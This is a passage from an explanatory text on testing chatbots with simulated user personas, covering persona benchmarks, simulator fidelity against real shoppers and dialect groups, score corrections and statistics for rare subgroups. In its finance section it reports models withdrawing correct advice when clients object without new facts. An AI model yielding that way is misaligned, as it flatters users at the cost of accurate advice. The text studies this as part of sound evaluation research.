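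Li and colleagues examined 82 traits, so a 20-point gap could appear by chance. Suppose each trait split the 1,000 personas into eight groups of 125. Two groups with the same true rate of about 50% would differ by 20 points or more only about 0.16% of the time. But eight groups form 28 pairs, so 82 traits would give 2,296 pairs, and three or four of those would show a gap that large by chance alone. After correcting for the number of traits tested, Li and colleagues found no significant association with any trait, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.51. They call the differences descriptive.

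That run also used the wrong personas. Only 43 of the 370 personas that the researchers could match agreed with the planned list, so its results are not comparable with those of the other two models that played the users, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both of those played the planned personas, but the share of users who gave a rating of 7 was 0.2% with Opus and 40.0% with Haiku. Which model played the users affected the answers far more than any trait seemed to.

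A group difference is more convincing if it appears with several models. In a test of a financial research chatbot, Li and colleagues compared personas with four levels of trust. The groups differed significantly in whether they would keep using the chatbot, and their order was the same with all three models. If the orders were random, all three would match about once in 576 tries. But part of this result may just reflect the persona's description, since a model given a description of a distrustful user can easily predict that the user would leave.

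Sometimes the model doesn't act on the persona at all. In one check, Li and colleagues compared the age band that each simulated user reported with the one in its persona. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all 1,000 matched, but with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about one in six did, which is what random guessing would produce. Researchers would learn very little about age by comparing age groups in those two runs.

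Writing style was easier to control. In 400 trials of traits such as humour, politeness and how much the user explains code, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the intended behaviour 91.5% of the time, though it also judged the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 79.2% of the time, also as judged by Claude Opus 4.8, and failed all 20 attempts to write like a long-winded user. Before comparing groups, a tester should read some conversations to check that the simulated users differ as intended.

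### The same tasks for different users

A tester can write a small panel of contrasting personas, rather than sample a large population, and give each persona the same tasks. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 806 tasks in six domains: health, coding, maths tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel planning. It tested 20 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

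Each domain has its own personas. The five patients, for example, include a medically informed person who volunteers details and a novice who is private and short of time. Both have the same illness and medical history. Customer service has eight personas, including somebody who doubts their own memory and somebody who gives up after a refusal. There is also a neutral user, who knows the same facts but has no persona.

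The simulated user's persona is on a private card that the tested model never sees, so the model can learn about the user only from the conversation. In every domain except maths, all the users start from the same opening question and the same first reply, so any later difference must come from how the conversation continues or from chance. In maths, the student writes the opening message in character, so the first exchange can differ too.

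Deng and colleagues report three separate scores. The *task score* measures whether the job got done, by a rule that suits the domain. The *needs score* measures how well the model met the requests the user made along the way. Each need earns 1 point if the model met it, half a point if it partly met it and nothing otherwise. Needs the user never mentioned don't count. Suppose a persona wants plain language, a short answer and a warning about risks, but never asks for the warning. If the model uses plain language and is only fairly brief, the score is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 75%.

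An audit of *simulator fidelity* checks whether the simulated user kept to its card and its facts, not whether it behaves like a real person. In the five domains with an overall verdict, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. Some failures came from the design. In finance, 21.9% of conversations with a "careful learner" failed, mostly because the shared opening question used language too expert for a beginner.

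The health audit was more detailed and shows that a simulated user can pass such a check while rarely showing its assigned traits. When a conversation gave the simulated patient a chance to show one of its traits, the informed, trusting patient did so 81% of the time and the distrustful, private novice only 18%, though the novice's behaviour was often compatible with its description. The distrustful, private novices may therefore have been less distinctive than their descriptions suggest.

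### Equal weights in a persona panel

The panel's designers decide how much each persona counts by setting its number of conversations. In customer service, every task has one conversation with each of the eight personas and three with the neutral user, so the neutral user accounts for 27% of a model's overall task score and each persona for 9%. These weights don't reflect how common such customers are, which nobody measured.

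The mix of personas has a fairly small effect on average task completion. Across the 14 models with full transcripts, average completion ranged from 65.1% for customers who want to know the reason for an outcome to 73.2% for those who doubt themselves, so any mix of the eight personas would give an average between those figures. Equal weights would give 69.4%. If half of all customers wanted reasons and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven types, the average would be 67.5%.

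The needs scores varied much more, from 37.1% to 87.9%. Without knowing how common each type is, a company could conclude only that its average lies somewhere in that range.

The weights can also become unequal by accident. Seven of the eight personas had needs to score, so each should have supplied 14% of the scored conversations. But the self-doubting customers, who had the lowest needs score, often didn't voice their need. They supplied less than 10%, so the worst-served group counted less toward the average than the others.

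### How far results differ between users

The table shows the gap in task score between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring user types in each domain, including the neutral user. Each score is an unweighted average over the 20 models.

| Domain | Tasks | Basis of the task score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 132 | Case handled exactly as the policy requires | 8.98 points |
| Coding | 100 | Program passes all tests | 8.14 points |
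| Health | 200 | Relevant medical questions covered | 7.02 points |
| Finance | 97 | Points on an expert's checklist | 3.09 points |
| Maths | 205 | Correct answer with valid reasoning | 1.57 points |

Deng and colleagues excluded the 72 travel tasks from this comparison because the original scoring rewards the model for recording a choice, even if the traveller wanted to postpone the decision.

The health gap is the most consistent. On the same cases, all 20 models scored higher with the informed, forthcoming patient than with the private, hurried novice, by an average of 7.08 points. This is probably because the models learned a much larger share of the medical facts from the informed patient (a difference of 15.9 points). But the score credits models for information that a patient volunteers unprompted, so part of the gap reflects the patient's effort rather than the model's. The gap still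 matters because a real patient who says little would need a model that asks more questions.

In coding, scores were lowest for a simulated professional who wanted detailed explanations, documented functions and explicit data types. Meeting these requests means rewriting the program, which can break it. In one case, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 left out a required input while reorganising its code for this user. In another, the user's questions about the model's reasoning exposed a mistake and led to a correct program.

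Customer service had the largest gap for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of the 132 tasks with self-doubting users and 72.0% with users who ask for reasons. Across models, asking for reasons usually affected how the model ended the case, while its decision was still correct. For example, a model would correctly restore a customer's service, and the customer would ask why it had stopped. If the model couldn't find a cause, it would offer to pass the case to a manager, although the policy required closing it. Among approved cases where a manager was an option, 31.2% of conversations with customers who ask for reasons ended that way, compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer.

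Customers who gave up early also caused failures. When a policy required the model to take a refused customer's phone number and notify a manager, they left before it had done so, and completion on those cases fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. Both results are failures to follow the company's procedure, and a real customer might not mind talking to a manager. A tester who cares more about the customer than the procedure needs to measure a different outcome.

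### Completed tasks and unmet needs

Across all 20 models, the self-doubting customer had the highest average task score, 78.7%, and the lowest needs score, 37.1%. This persona is unsure about a fact, such as something in an order, and wants the company to check its records. Models often accepted the customer's own correction and carried on, so they could complete the task without settling the doubt.

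The cases in which the policy itself required the check support this explanation. In those cases, models met the need in 86% of the scored conversations, compared with 26% elsewhere. Models were able to check the record, but seldom did so when only the customer told them to.

Maths shows a similar pattern. Some students wanted a hint so that they could try the next step themselves, and others wanted a demonstration. Average correctness hardly differed between students, but models averaged 75.3 points out of 100 for respecting requests for hints and 86.6 for demonstrations. All 20 models scored higher on demonstrations, and the gap was the same among tasks that a model solved correctly for every persona. A student who wants to learn by trying may therefore get the right answer too early, even though the response would be scored as correct.

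Meeting a user's requests can also make the advice worse. In finance, Deng and colleagues measured how many of the correct positions in a model's first reply it had dropped by the end of the conversation. Models dropped 14.9% of them when clients challenged the advice, compared with 5.9% for clients with other standard personas. On one question, 16 of the 17 models that first gave the expert's preferred answer withdrew it after the client objected, though the client gave no new facts. Needs scores often remained high in such conversations because the client had asked for reasons and a sense of the uncertainty, both of which a vague answer can supply.

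Model rankings also depend on which score is used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average task score but ranked fifth on needs, while GPT-6 Astra ranked third on tasks and first on needs. OpenAI's models took the first four places on needs, but this may be partly an effect of the judging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one of the models tested, also played most of the simulated users and did most of the grading, and it might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. In finance, OpenAI's models also had shorter conversations, and Deng and colleagues could not separate this explanation from the possible effect of the judging.

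Missing conversations also make the needs rankings less reliable. GPT-6 Astra's needs score for coding comes from only 24 of 600 planned conversations, while Google's two models have scores for all 600. If the missing conversations differ from the scored ones, including them could change the order.

### Chance, selection and bundled traits

Deng and colleagues highlight the largest gap they found for a single model in each domain, and state that these gaps don't represent a typical effect. In customer service, eight personas form 28 pairs, so 20 models give 560 possible comparisons, and chance will usually exaggerate the largest of them. The neutral customer is a steadier reference point for GPT-6 Astra, which completed 87.9% of tasks with that customer. Its completion rate was 15.9 points lower when the customer asked for reasons and 6.8 points higher when the customer expressed self-doubt.

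A persona's effect on one model has a margin of error of about 6 points here. The 15.9-point drop is well outside that margin, while the 6.8-point rise barely exceeds it. Users who asked for reasons also lowered completion by an average of 7.5 points across the 14 models with full transcripts, and the drop was statistically significant for seven of them. There is therefore good evidence that asking for reasons lowers completion, but the 22.7-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

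A gap in maths is much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 25 of 29 proof problems (86.2%) with a student who likes examples and 20 (69.0%) with one who prefers to work independently, a difference of five problems. Each student had one conversation per problem. If the results differed on only those five problems, chance alone would produce a five-to-nothing split, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This was also one of 300 possible comparisons, because six personas form 15 pairs and there were 20 models. For maths as a whole, the largest gap was 8.0 points, for xAI's Grok 4.6. A 95% range that allows for choosing the largest gap runs from −0.8 to 16.9 points, so it includes zero.

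The choice of tasks also enlarged the average gaps. From 200 coding problems, Deng and colleagues kept 100 on which earlier runs had shown a difference between users or an unmet need. From 361 finance questions, they kept 97, mainly because the quality of advice had repeatedly differed between clients. They chose the customer-service cases and personas partly because a pilot had shown that the customer's behaviour could change the result. This is a sensible way to study how such differences arise, but the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

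Most of the personas combine several traits, which makes the cause of a gap harder to identify. The two patients whose scores were 7 points apart differ in medical knowledge, concern for privacy, patience and willingness to volunteer information, so a developer would not know from the gap alone which of these to address. Two other pairs of patients differ only in how much they trust the doctor, and the average scores in each pair were within about 0.2 points of each other. Initial trust alone therefore seems to matter little, although the audit found that the simulated patients often failed to show their distrust. In customer service, each persona changes only one trait, so the results are easier to interpret.

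The neutral user is not always a fair baseline. In finance, 60% of neutral clients left after the first reply, compared with 7% of clients with a persona. Longer conversations gave the models more chances to mention points on the expert's checklist, so conversations with persona clients scored about two points higher on average. The higher scores don't mean those clients received a better final recommendation. Comparing personas whose conversations have similar lengths would reduce this problem.

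### Two related tests

In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) chose personas by their relevance to a product. For each of several surveys, chatbots and websites, they searched a public collection for the 50 personas whose descriptions best matched it. The simulated users tried the product and then rated it themselves. Simulated salon and nail professionals rated a chatbot that recommends beauty products lower than simulated users who wanted everyday care products did, because the catalogue often lacked professional supplies.

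This method suits a company that wants quick feedback from its likely customers, but it can miss people the company did not expect. The 50 beauty users also fell into five groups, averaging only ten users each. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared the simulated users' ratings with those of real users. A simulated user's rating is also weaker evidence of service than a separate check of what the model did.

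PersonaCUABench (2026) uses simulated users to test AI agents that operate a computer. According to Deng and colleagues, it changes only the persona of the person making the request, and agents complete substantially fewer tasks than with the original instructions. Part of that drop could come from adding any persona at all, as it could when a biography is placed before exam questions.

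## Checking simulated users against real people

A simulated user can follow its persona exactly and still behave unlike anyone the persona describes. *Simulator fidelity* is how closely simulated users' behavior matches that of the real users they represent. To measure it, testers have both groups do the same tasks with the same chat model and compare the results.

### Outcomes, behaviour and spread

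The most important comparison is the *task outcome*, meaning whether the model succeeds about as often with simulated users as with real ones. Testers should also compare *behaviour*, such as how much users reveal at once and how they react to a mistake, because a simulator can match the real success rate even if its users behave differently from real people. They should also compare *spread*, meaning how much the users in one group differ from each other.

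If simulated users vary less than real ones, they can match a group's average behaviour and still produce the wrong score for the group. Suppose half of a group's real users write very short messages and half write long ones. The model succeeds for 40% of the users who write short messages and 90% of those who write long ones, or 65% overall. The simulated users all write messages of medium length, and the model succeeds for 85% of them. Their average message length is correct, but the group's score is 20 percentage points too high, and the tester doesn't learn that the model fails most users who write short messages.

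In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) call loss of variety the most consistent failure of simulated survey respondents. Too few of them give extreme answers, so a group with many opinions appears to have one typical opinion. Simulated answers can also vary more than human ones, so Kutzner and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much narrower or wider than the human spread a simulated group's answers may be.

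They also recommend making every comparison separately for each group, since opposite errors in two groups cancel out in the total.

### Real shoppers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* made this comparison for several groups of people. The researchers chose 18 of τ-Bench's shopping tasks, three from each of the six difficulty levels described earlier, which run from 0% to 100% success with a simulated shopper. GPT-4o was the shop's assistant in every conversation. A conversation counted as a success if the shop's database ended up exactly right and the assistant had given all the information requested.

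In the US, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four tasks, two harder and two easier. The researchers removed hints about the shopper's identity and manner from the instructions so participants would write in their own way.

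| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| Black, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
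| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The assistant's success rate was 11.2 percentage points lower for Black participants than for White participants. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 18.7 points. The overall gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

### The calibration error

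The last column measures how badly the simulated shoppers predicted each group's results. For each difficulty level, write *h* for the success rate with real people, *s* for the rate with simulated users and *w* for the level's share of the real conversations. Then

calibration error = *w*₁|*h*₁ − *s*₁| + *w*₂|*h*₂ − *s*₂| + … + *w*₆|*h*₆ − *s*₆|

The vertical bars mean that the sign of each gap is ignored. Here is a smaller case with three levels and invented numbers.

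| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Simulated users | Real users | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 50% | 3 points |
| Easy | 30% | 100% | 80% | 6 points |
| All | 100% | 56% | 55% | 17 points |

The two averages differ by only one point, but the calibration error is 17.

In the study, the assistant's average success rate across the six levels was 50% with simulated users, almost the same as the 50.6% for White participants, even though the calibration error for that group was 11.7. For Black participants, the simulated average was more than 10 points too high. Among all US participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% on tasks from the 60% level.

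Part of the calibration error comes from the method. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. An assistant that succeeds on a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so even a new batch of simulated users would probably have scored above 0% on the "hardest" tasks. Small samples also inflate the measure, because it ignores whether each error is positive or negative, so chance errors can't cancel out. In a group of 40 people, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 5 points even if the simulated rates were exactly right. But both problems affect all the groups in much the same way, so they don't explain why the error was nearly twice as large for Black participants.

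### What the shopping study can't separate

All the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the two groups. The oldest Black group had only 22 people, so the 18.7-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

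Some of the gap may also reflect how participants carried out their tasks rather than how well the assistant served them, since they were acting out written instructions, not buying things for themselves. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people and blamed the person in 62.2% of them and the assistant in 24.5%. In failed conversations with simulated users, they blamed the simulated user in 40.0% and the assistant in 48.9%. They did not report these shares by group, so a reader can't tell whether one group misread the instructions more often.

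The study compared every group with the same generic simulated shopper, so it shows that one simulated user can't represent everyone, but it didn't test whether a persona written for each group would do better. It also used an old model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because it was older than τ-Bench and couldn't have been trained on its tasks. A current assistant might have a smaller gap, or none.

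Which model plays the shopper matters almost as much as the dialect gap. Across all 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the shopper and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Customers who are too easy to help

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), tested a newer assistant, GPT-5.2, on all 165 of τ-Bench's shopping and airline tasks. Both 451 people and 31 language models played the customer. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

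The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier. They gave all the details at the start, whereas people often left some out. When the assistant made a mistake, people complained, but simulated customers tended to try another approach without comment. The simulated customers were also more uniform in style. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

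The researchers scored the match on each behaviour as

match = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of both rates)

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's short messages score 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7 out of 100, and its polite ones about 48. An overall index averages six scores: four for kinds of behaviour, one for task outcomes and one for how customers rated the service. When the researchers compared separate batches of people with each other, the index was 92.9. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.

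Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate people, and the assistant succeeded less often with them than with real customers. The researchers attribute this to these four models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator that makes tasks harder is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

The study also casts doubt on τ-Bench's measure of success. People rated 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures as successes, and a third of those it marked as successes as failures or only partial successes. A simulator could therefore match τ-Bench's success rate exactly and still be a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted.

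The study did not compare demographic groups. But if simulated customers are patient and volunteer everything, testers will probably miss the problems of groups whose members say little or give up quickly.

### The distance between real and simulated behaviour

An index like this covers only the behaviours that its designers thought of. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, published in May 2026, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the whole range of behaviour. They started with 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which held their own conversations, and then took four steps:

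1. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to replies and gave background information.
2. Another model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers.
3. An algorithm sorted the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compared each cluster's share of the real conversations with its share of the simulated ones.

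If a cluster of curt commands contains 10% of real conversations and 1% of simulated ones, the simulator mostly misses that behaviour. If the shares are reversed, it produces that behaviour far more often than people do. The researchers summarised the differences across all clusters with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and rises as they differ more.

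As a baseline, the researchers measured the distance between two sets of different people with similar goals, which was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246 from real users. For writing, UserLM-8b was closest at 0.411, but training on WildChat gave it an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.466. Its simulated coding users missed many of the terse, commanding messages that people write and added greetings, thanks and farewells.

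Mixing simulators can help when they miss different behaviours. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the distance to 0.226, still about eight times the distance between real users. Mixing two models that behaved alike did not help.

These comparisons pool all the users. A simulator could reproduce the overall mix of curt and chatty messages but assign them to the wrong users, for example by making every young persona curt and every older one chatty. To check for this, testers would have to repeat the comparison within each group. Fewer clusters would suit smaller groups, and the ranking of the 24 simulators hardly changed when Mehri and colleagues used 50 clusters instead of 500.

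### Simulated users who change with the test

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated user's age, race and habits may change with the chatbot it talks to, while a real person's stay the same. A short persona leaves most traits open, and the language model fills them in from the conversation. In the paper's example, a simulated user described only as a "30-year-old man" talks to two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete with the coach who discusses exercise in technical terms, and somebody less active with the coach who speaks more generally.

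If simulated users take on different traits with different chatbots, two equally good chatbots can get different satisfaction scores. Suppose athletes are satisfied 80% of the time and other people 50% of the time with either of two coaching chatbots. If 70% of simulated users become athletes with the first chatbot and 30% with the second, satisfaction will be 71% for the first and 59% for the second, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in users.

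To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about traits that a conversation shouldn't change, such as race and political party. In one experiment, an assistant praised or criticised a book or film, and the simulated user then answered one of these questions. They ran 30 conversations per condition (fewer for Gemini 3 Flash) with each of 100 personas specified only by age and sex. With most of the models, the users' answers differed between the two conditions. As with identity cues, testers should run the same condition twice to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

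The remedy is to write more traits into the persona and keep them the same in both conditions. In a survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the problem worse for several models, but adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the test usually reduced it. For a group comparison, "a woman over 55" is therefore too short a persona, because two chatbots tested with it may in effect be serving women who differ in other traits.

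### Simulators based on real conversations

Several projects have tried to make simulated users more realistic by basing them on records of real ones. *RealUserSim* (2026) extracted 7,275 behaviour profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. Without these profiles, models wrote too formally and matched real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time. When models were given handwritten instructions instead, they exaggerated them. In a test with 600 conversations, the profiles raised the match rate across five aspects of behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%.

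With these profiles, assistants' success on τ-Bench fell by an average of 3.2% to 3.5%. *RealUserSim* presents this as a realistic stress test, but the lower score is more realistic only if assistants also score that low with real people.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) checked several methods, including RealUserSim, against 483 of the human conversations on τ-Bench. Simulators that sounded more human did not necessarily reproduce the assistant's successes and failures. Measures of similarity to a particular person also ranked the methods differently. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, RealUserSim scored slightly higher than the paper's own method, CUE, on one such measure (0.30 against 0.27) and much lower on another (0.14 against 0.38).

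CUE condenses a real conversation into a list of numbers and turns those numbers into instructions for the simulated user. It came closer to the human success rates than other persona-based methods did. But when CUE imitated a particular person, it worked from that person's finished conversation, and the researchers can't rule out that the instructions contained clues about how it ended.

Simulators can also be trained on real conversations. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulator without this training rarely made human mistakes and greatly overestimated how many questions people would answer correctly with a chatbot's help. Training raised the correlation between the simulator's accuracy and real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 94.0 for a small trained simulator on RealUserSim's fidelity test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. That test measures how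 closely a simulator resembles real users, but not whether chatbots succeed as often with the simulator as with people.

Correcting one behaviour at a time doesn't make simulated users match real people. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real users sent an average of 4.3 messages, while simulators guided only by a prompt mostly sent between 6 and 9. A limit on length brought one simulator's average down to 4.5 messages, but its messages averaged 92 words, compared with 113 for real users.

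Fidelity scores can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, dropping the user's requirements or favouring one assistant. They checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults, and the behaviour index from the 451-person study detected none. Their own set detected all ten, but the same researchers designed both the faults and the measures, so it may miss faults they didn't anticipate.

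Real conversations are also limited for testing group by group, because they only provide evidence about the people who took part. If few older people used WildChat, a simulator based on it has little data on how older people behave.

### Correcting the score with a few real users

Testers don't need a perfect simulator if they can measure its error. They can run many simulated conversations, repeat a random sample of them with real people, and subtract the average overestimate:

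corrected score = simulated score − average overestimate in the matched cases

A case is matched if a real person of the same type as the simulated user does the same task with the same model. Suppose a model succeeds in 68% of 10,000 simulated conversations, and 100 matched cases show that simulation overestimates success by 20 percentage points. The corrected success rate is 48%.

The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the 100 cases. Suppose the model succeeded only with the simulated user in 25 of them, only with the real person in 5, and had the same result with both in 70. The overestimate is then 25 − 5, or 20 points, and its standard error is

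√((0.30 − 0.20²) / 100) = 0.051

The 0.30 is the share of cases in which the results differed. This gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 58%. The simulated score's margin is 0.9 points, so running a million more simulated conversations would barely change the total margin.

In this example, the simulation adds nothing, because the 100 real conversations alone would give 48% with the same margin of about 10 points. Simulated results improve precision only if, apart from the overestimate, they usually match the real results case by case. If the model had succeeded with only the simulated user in 20 of the 100 cases, and with only the real person in none, the margin would shrink to about 8 points, roughly what 150 real conversations would give without simulation.

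### Corrections that fail for another group

A correction also has to be measured on the group it will be applied to. In *Lost in Simulation*, the average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 50.6% with White participants. A tester who had recruited only White participants would have added 0.6 points to the simulated average and predicted 50.6% for Black participants too, which is 11.2 points too high. A correction based on all the US participants would have predicted their overall rate, 45.2%, for both groups and hidden the gap between them.

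More generally, subtracting the same correction *c* from two groups' simulated scores leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(*s*₁ − *c*) − (*s*₂ − *c*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂

If simulation gets the gap between two groups wrong, a shared correction can't fix it.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how well corrections to simulated survey answers transfer between countries. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real people. Zerhoudi then calculated the average error for each answer in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, so about two-thirds of it remained. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the error larger, so the improvement was not accidental.

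An analysis of the errors helps explain this. About 58% of their variance was common to all six models, and roughly a third of that shared variance differed by country. A correction learned in other countries can't remove the country-specific part. These were errors in survey answers, and nobody has shown that errors in task success divide the same way.

The simulators' shared errors also mean that agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. Zerhoudi examined simulated differences between countries and set aside the fifth on which the models disagreed most, to be replaced by human data. Among the remaining differences that the data could settle, 54.8% were still wrong by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 63.7% before.

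Each group therefore needs some real cases. In the earlier example, 100 matched cases gave a margin of error of about 10 points for one group. With 100 from each of two groups, the margin for the gap between them would be about 14 points. The tester could then detect a gap as large as the one between the oldest participants in the shopping study, but probably not one of 11 points.

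## Finding failures that affect rare types of user

A hundred real users from a group are enough to reveal a large problem, but if the group makes up 1% of all users, a random sample needs about 10,000 people to include that many. Some badly served groups are even rarer. Testers often can't recruit their members directly, because nobody keeps a list of users who are easily persuaded or in a mental-health crisis.

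### The number of users a test needs

Suppose a model succeeds for 80% of most users but only 75% of a small group. Testers usually want at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of users they need from each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The middle term measures how much results vary between users. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many users.

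| Success rate in the small group | Users needed per group | Random sample if the group is 1% of users | Random sample if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,090 | 109,000 | 1.09 million |
| 70% | 290 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 60% | 80 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The same numbers apply when an update lowers one group's success rate from 80% to 75%: the tester needs 1,090 members of the group before the update and another 1,090 after it. Comparing a small group with everybody else takes only about 530 of its members, because a large random sample measures the majority's score almost exactly. If the group makes up 1% of users, finding 530 members still takes a random sample of 53,000. Oversampling the group avoids most of this extra testing, but only if the tester can tell who belongs to it before the test.

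Finding no failures at all can also be misleading. If a model fails a group at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 conversations without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1%. In a random sample of 10,000 users, a group with a 0.07% share would supply about seven people. Even if the model served all seven well, it could still be failing about a third of the group. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

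### False alarms among many groups

Testers who look at many small groups will also find gaps that don't exist. Suppose a model succeeds for 80% of users in each of 50 groups, and a tester samples 100 users from each. Each group's measured score has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the lowest of the 50 scores will be about 2.25 standard errors below the true value, so the group that appears worst served will score about 71%. That result would count as statistically significant if it were the only group tested. With 50 separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

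The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. A group is then flagged only if it meets a 0.1% threshold, which here means scoring below about 67%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also misses real problems. A group with a true success rate of 70% would be flagged less than a quarter of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the tester reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/50, the second with 0.05 × 2/50, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that group and every group before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02. Their limits are 0.001, 0.002,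 0.003 and 0.004, so if no later p-value is below its own limit, the tester reports three groups. Bonferroni would have kept only one. The procedure suits a first search, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test.

The follow-up should use new users. If the group that scored 71% was just unlucky, a fresh sample will probably score close to 80%. The tester is now making only one comparison, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. If the group's true rate is 71%, about 170 new users would give an 80% chance of detecting that it is below 80%. But the lowest of many scores usually exaggerates the problem, so it is safer to plan for a smaller gap. For a true rate of 75%, the follow-up needs the 530 users calculated above.

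Choosing the groups in advance also limits false alarms, because a tester who keeps redrawing them after seeing the results will eventually find a gap by chance. Kutzner and colleagues therefore use the word "subgroup" only for groups specified before validation begins.

### Borrowing data from similar groups

Some groups are too small for any follow-up. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical test set of 5,000 patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

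The alternative is to estimate each group's score partly from the other groups. One version, empirical Bayes, works like the partial pooling in HUMAINE. It keeps only a fraction τ² / (τ² + *s*²) of a group's measured distance from the average, where τ is how far groups' true scores typically differ from the average and *s* is the standard error of the group's measured score. Suppose the average across groups is 80%, τ is 4 points and a group of 25 users scores 60%. The standard error is about 8 points, so the fraction is 16 / (16 + 64), or 0.2, and the estimate is 76%. With 400 users, the standard error would be 2 points and the estimate 64%.

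For a typical group, this adjustment reduces the usual error in a score based on 25 users from about 8 points to about 3.6.

Herlihy and colleagues' own method, structured regression, also uses what the groups have in common. It predicts each group's score by adding up terms for its traits:

predicted score = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

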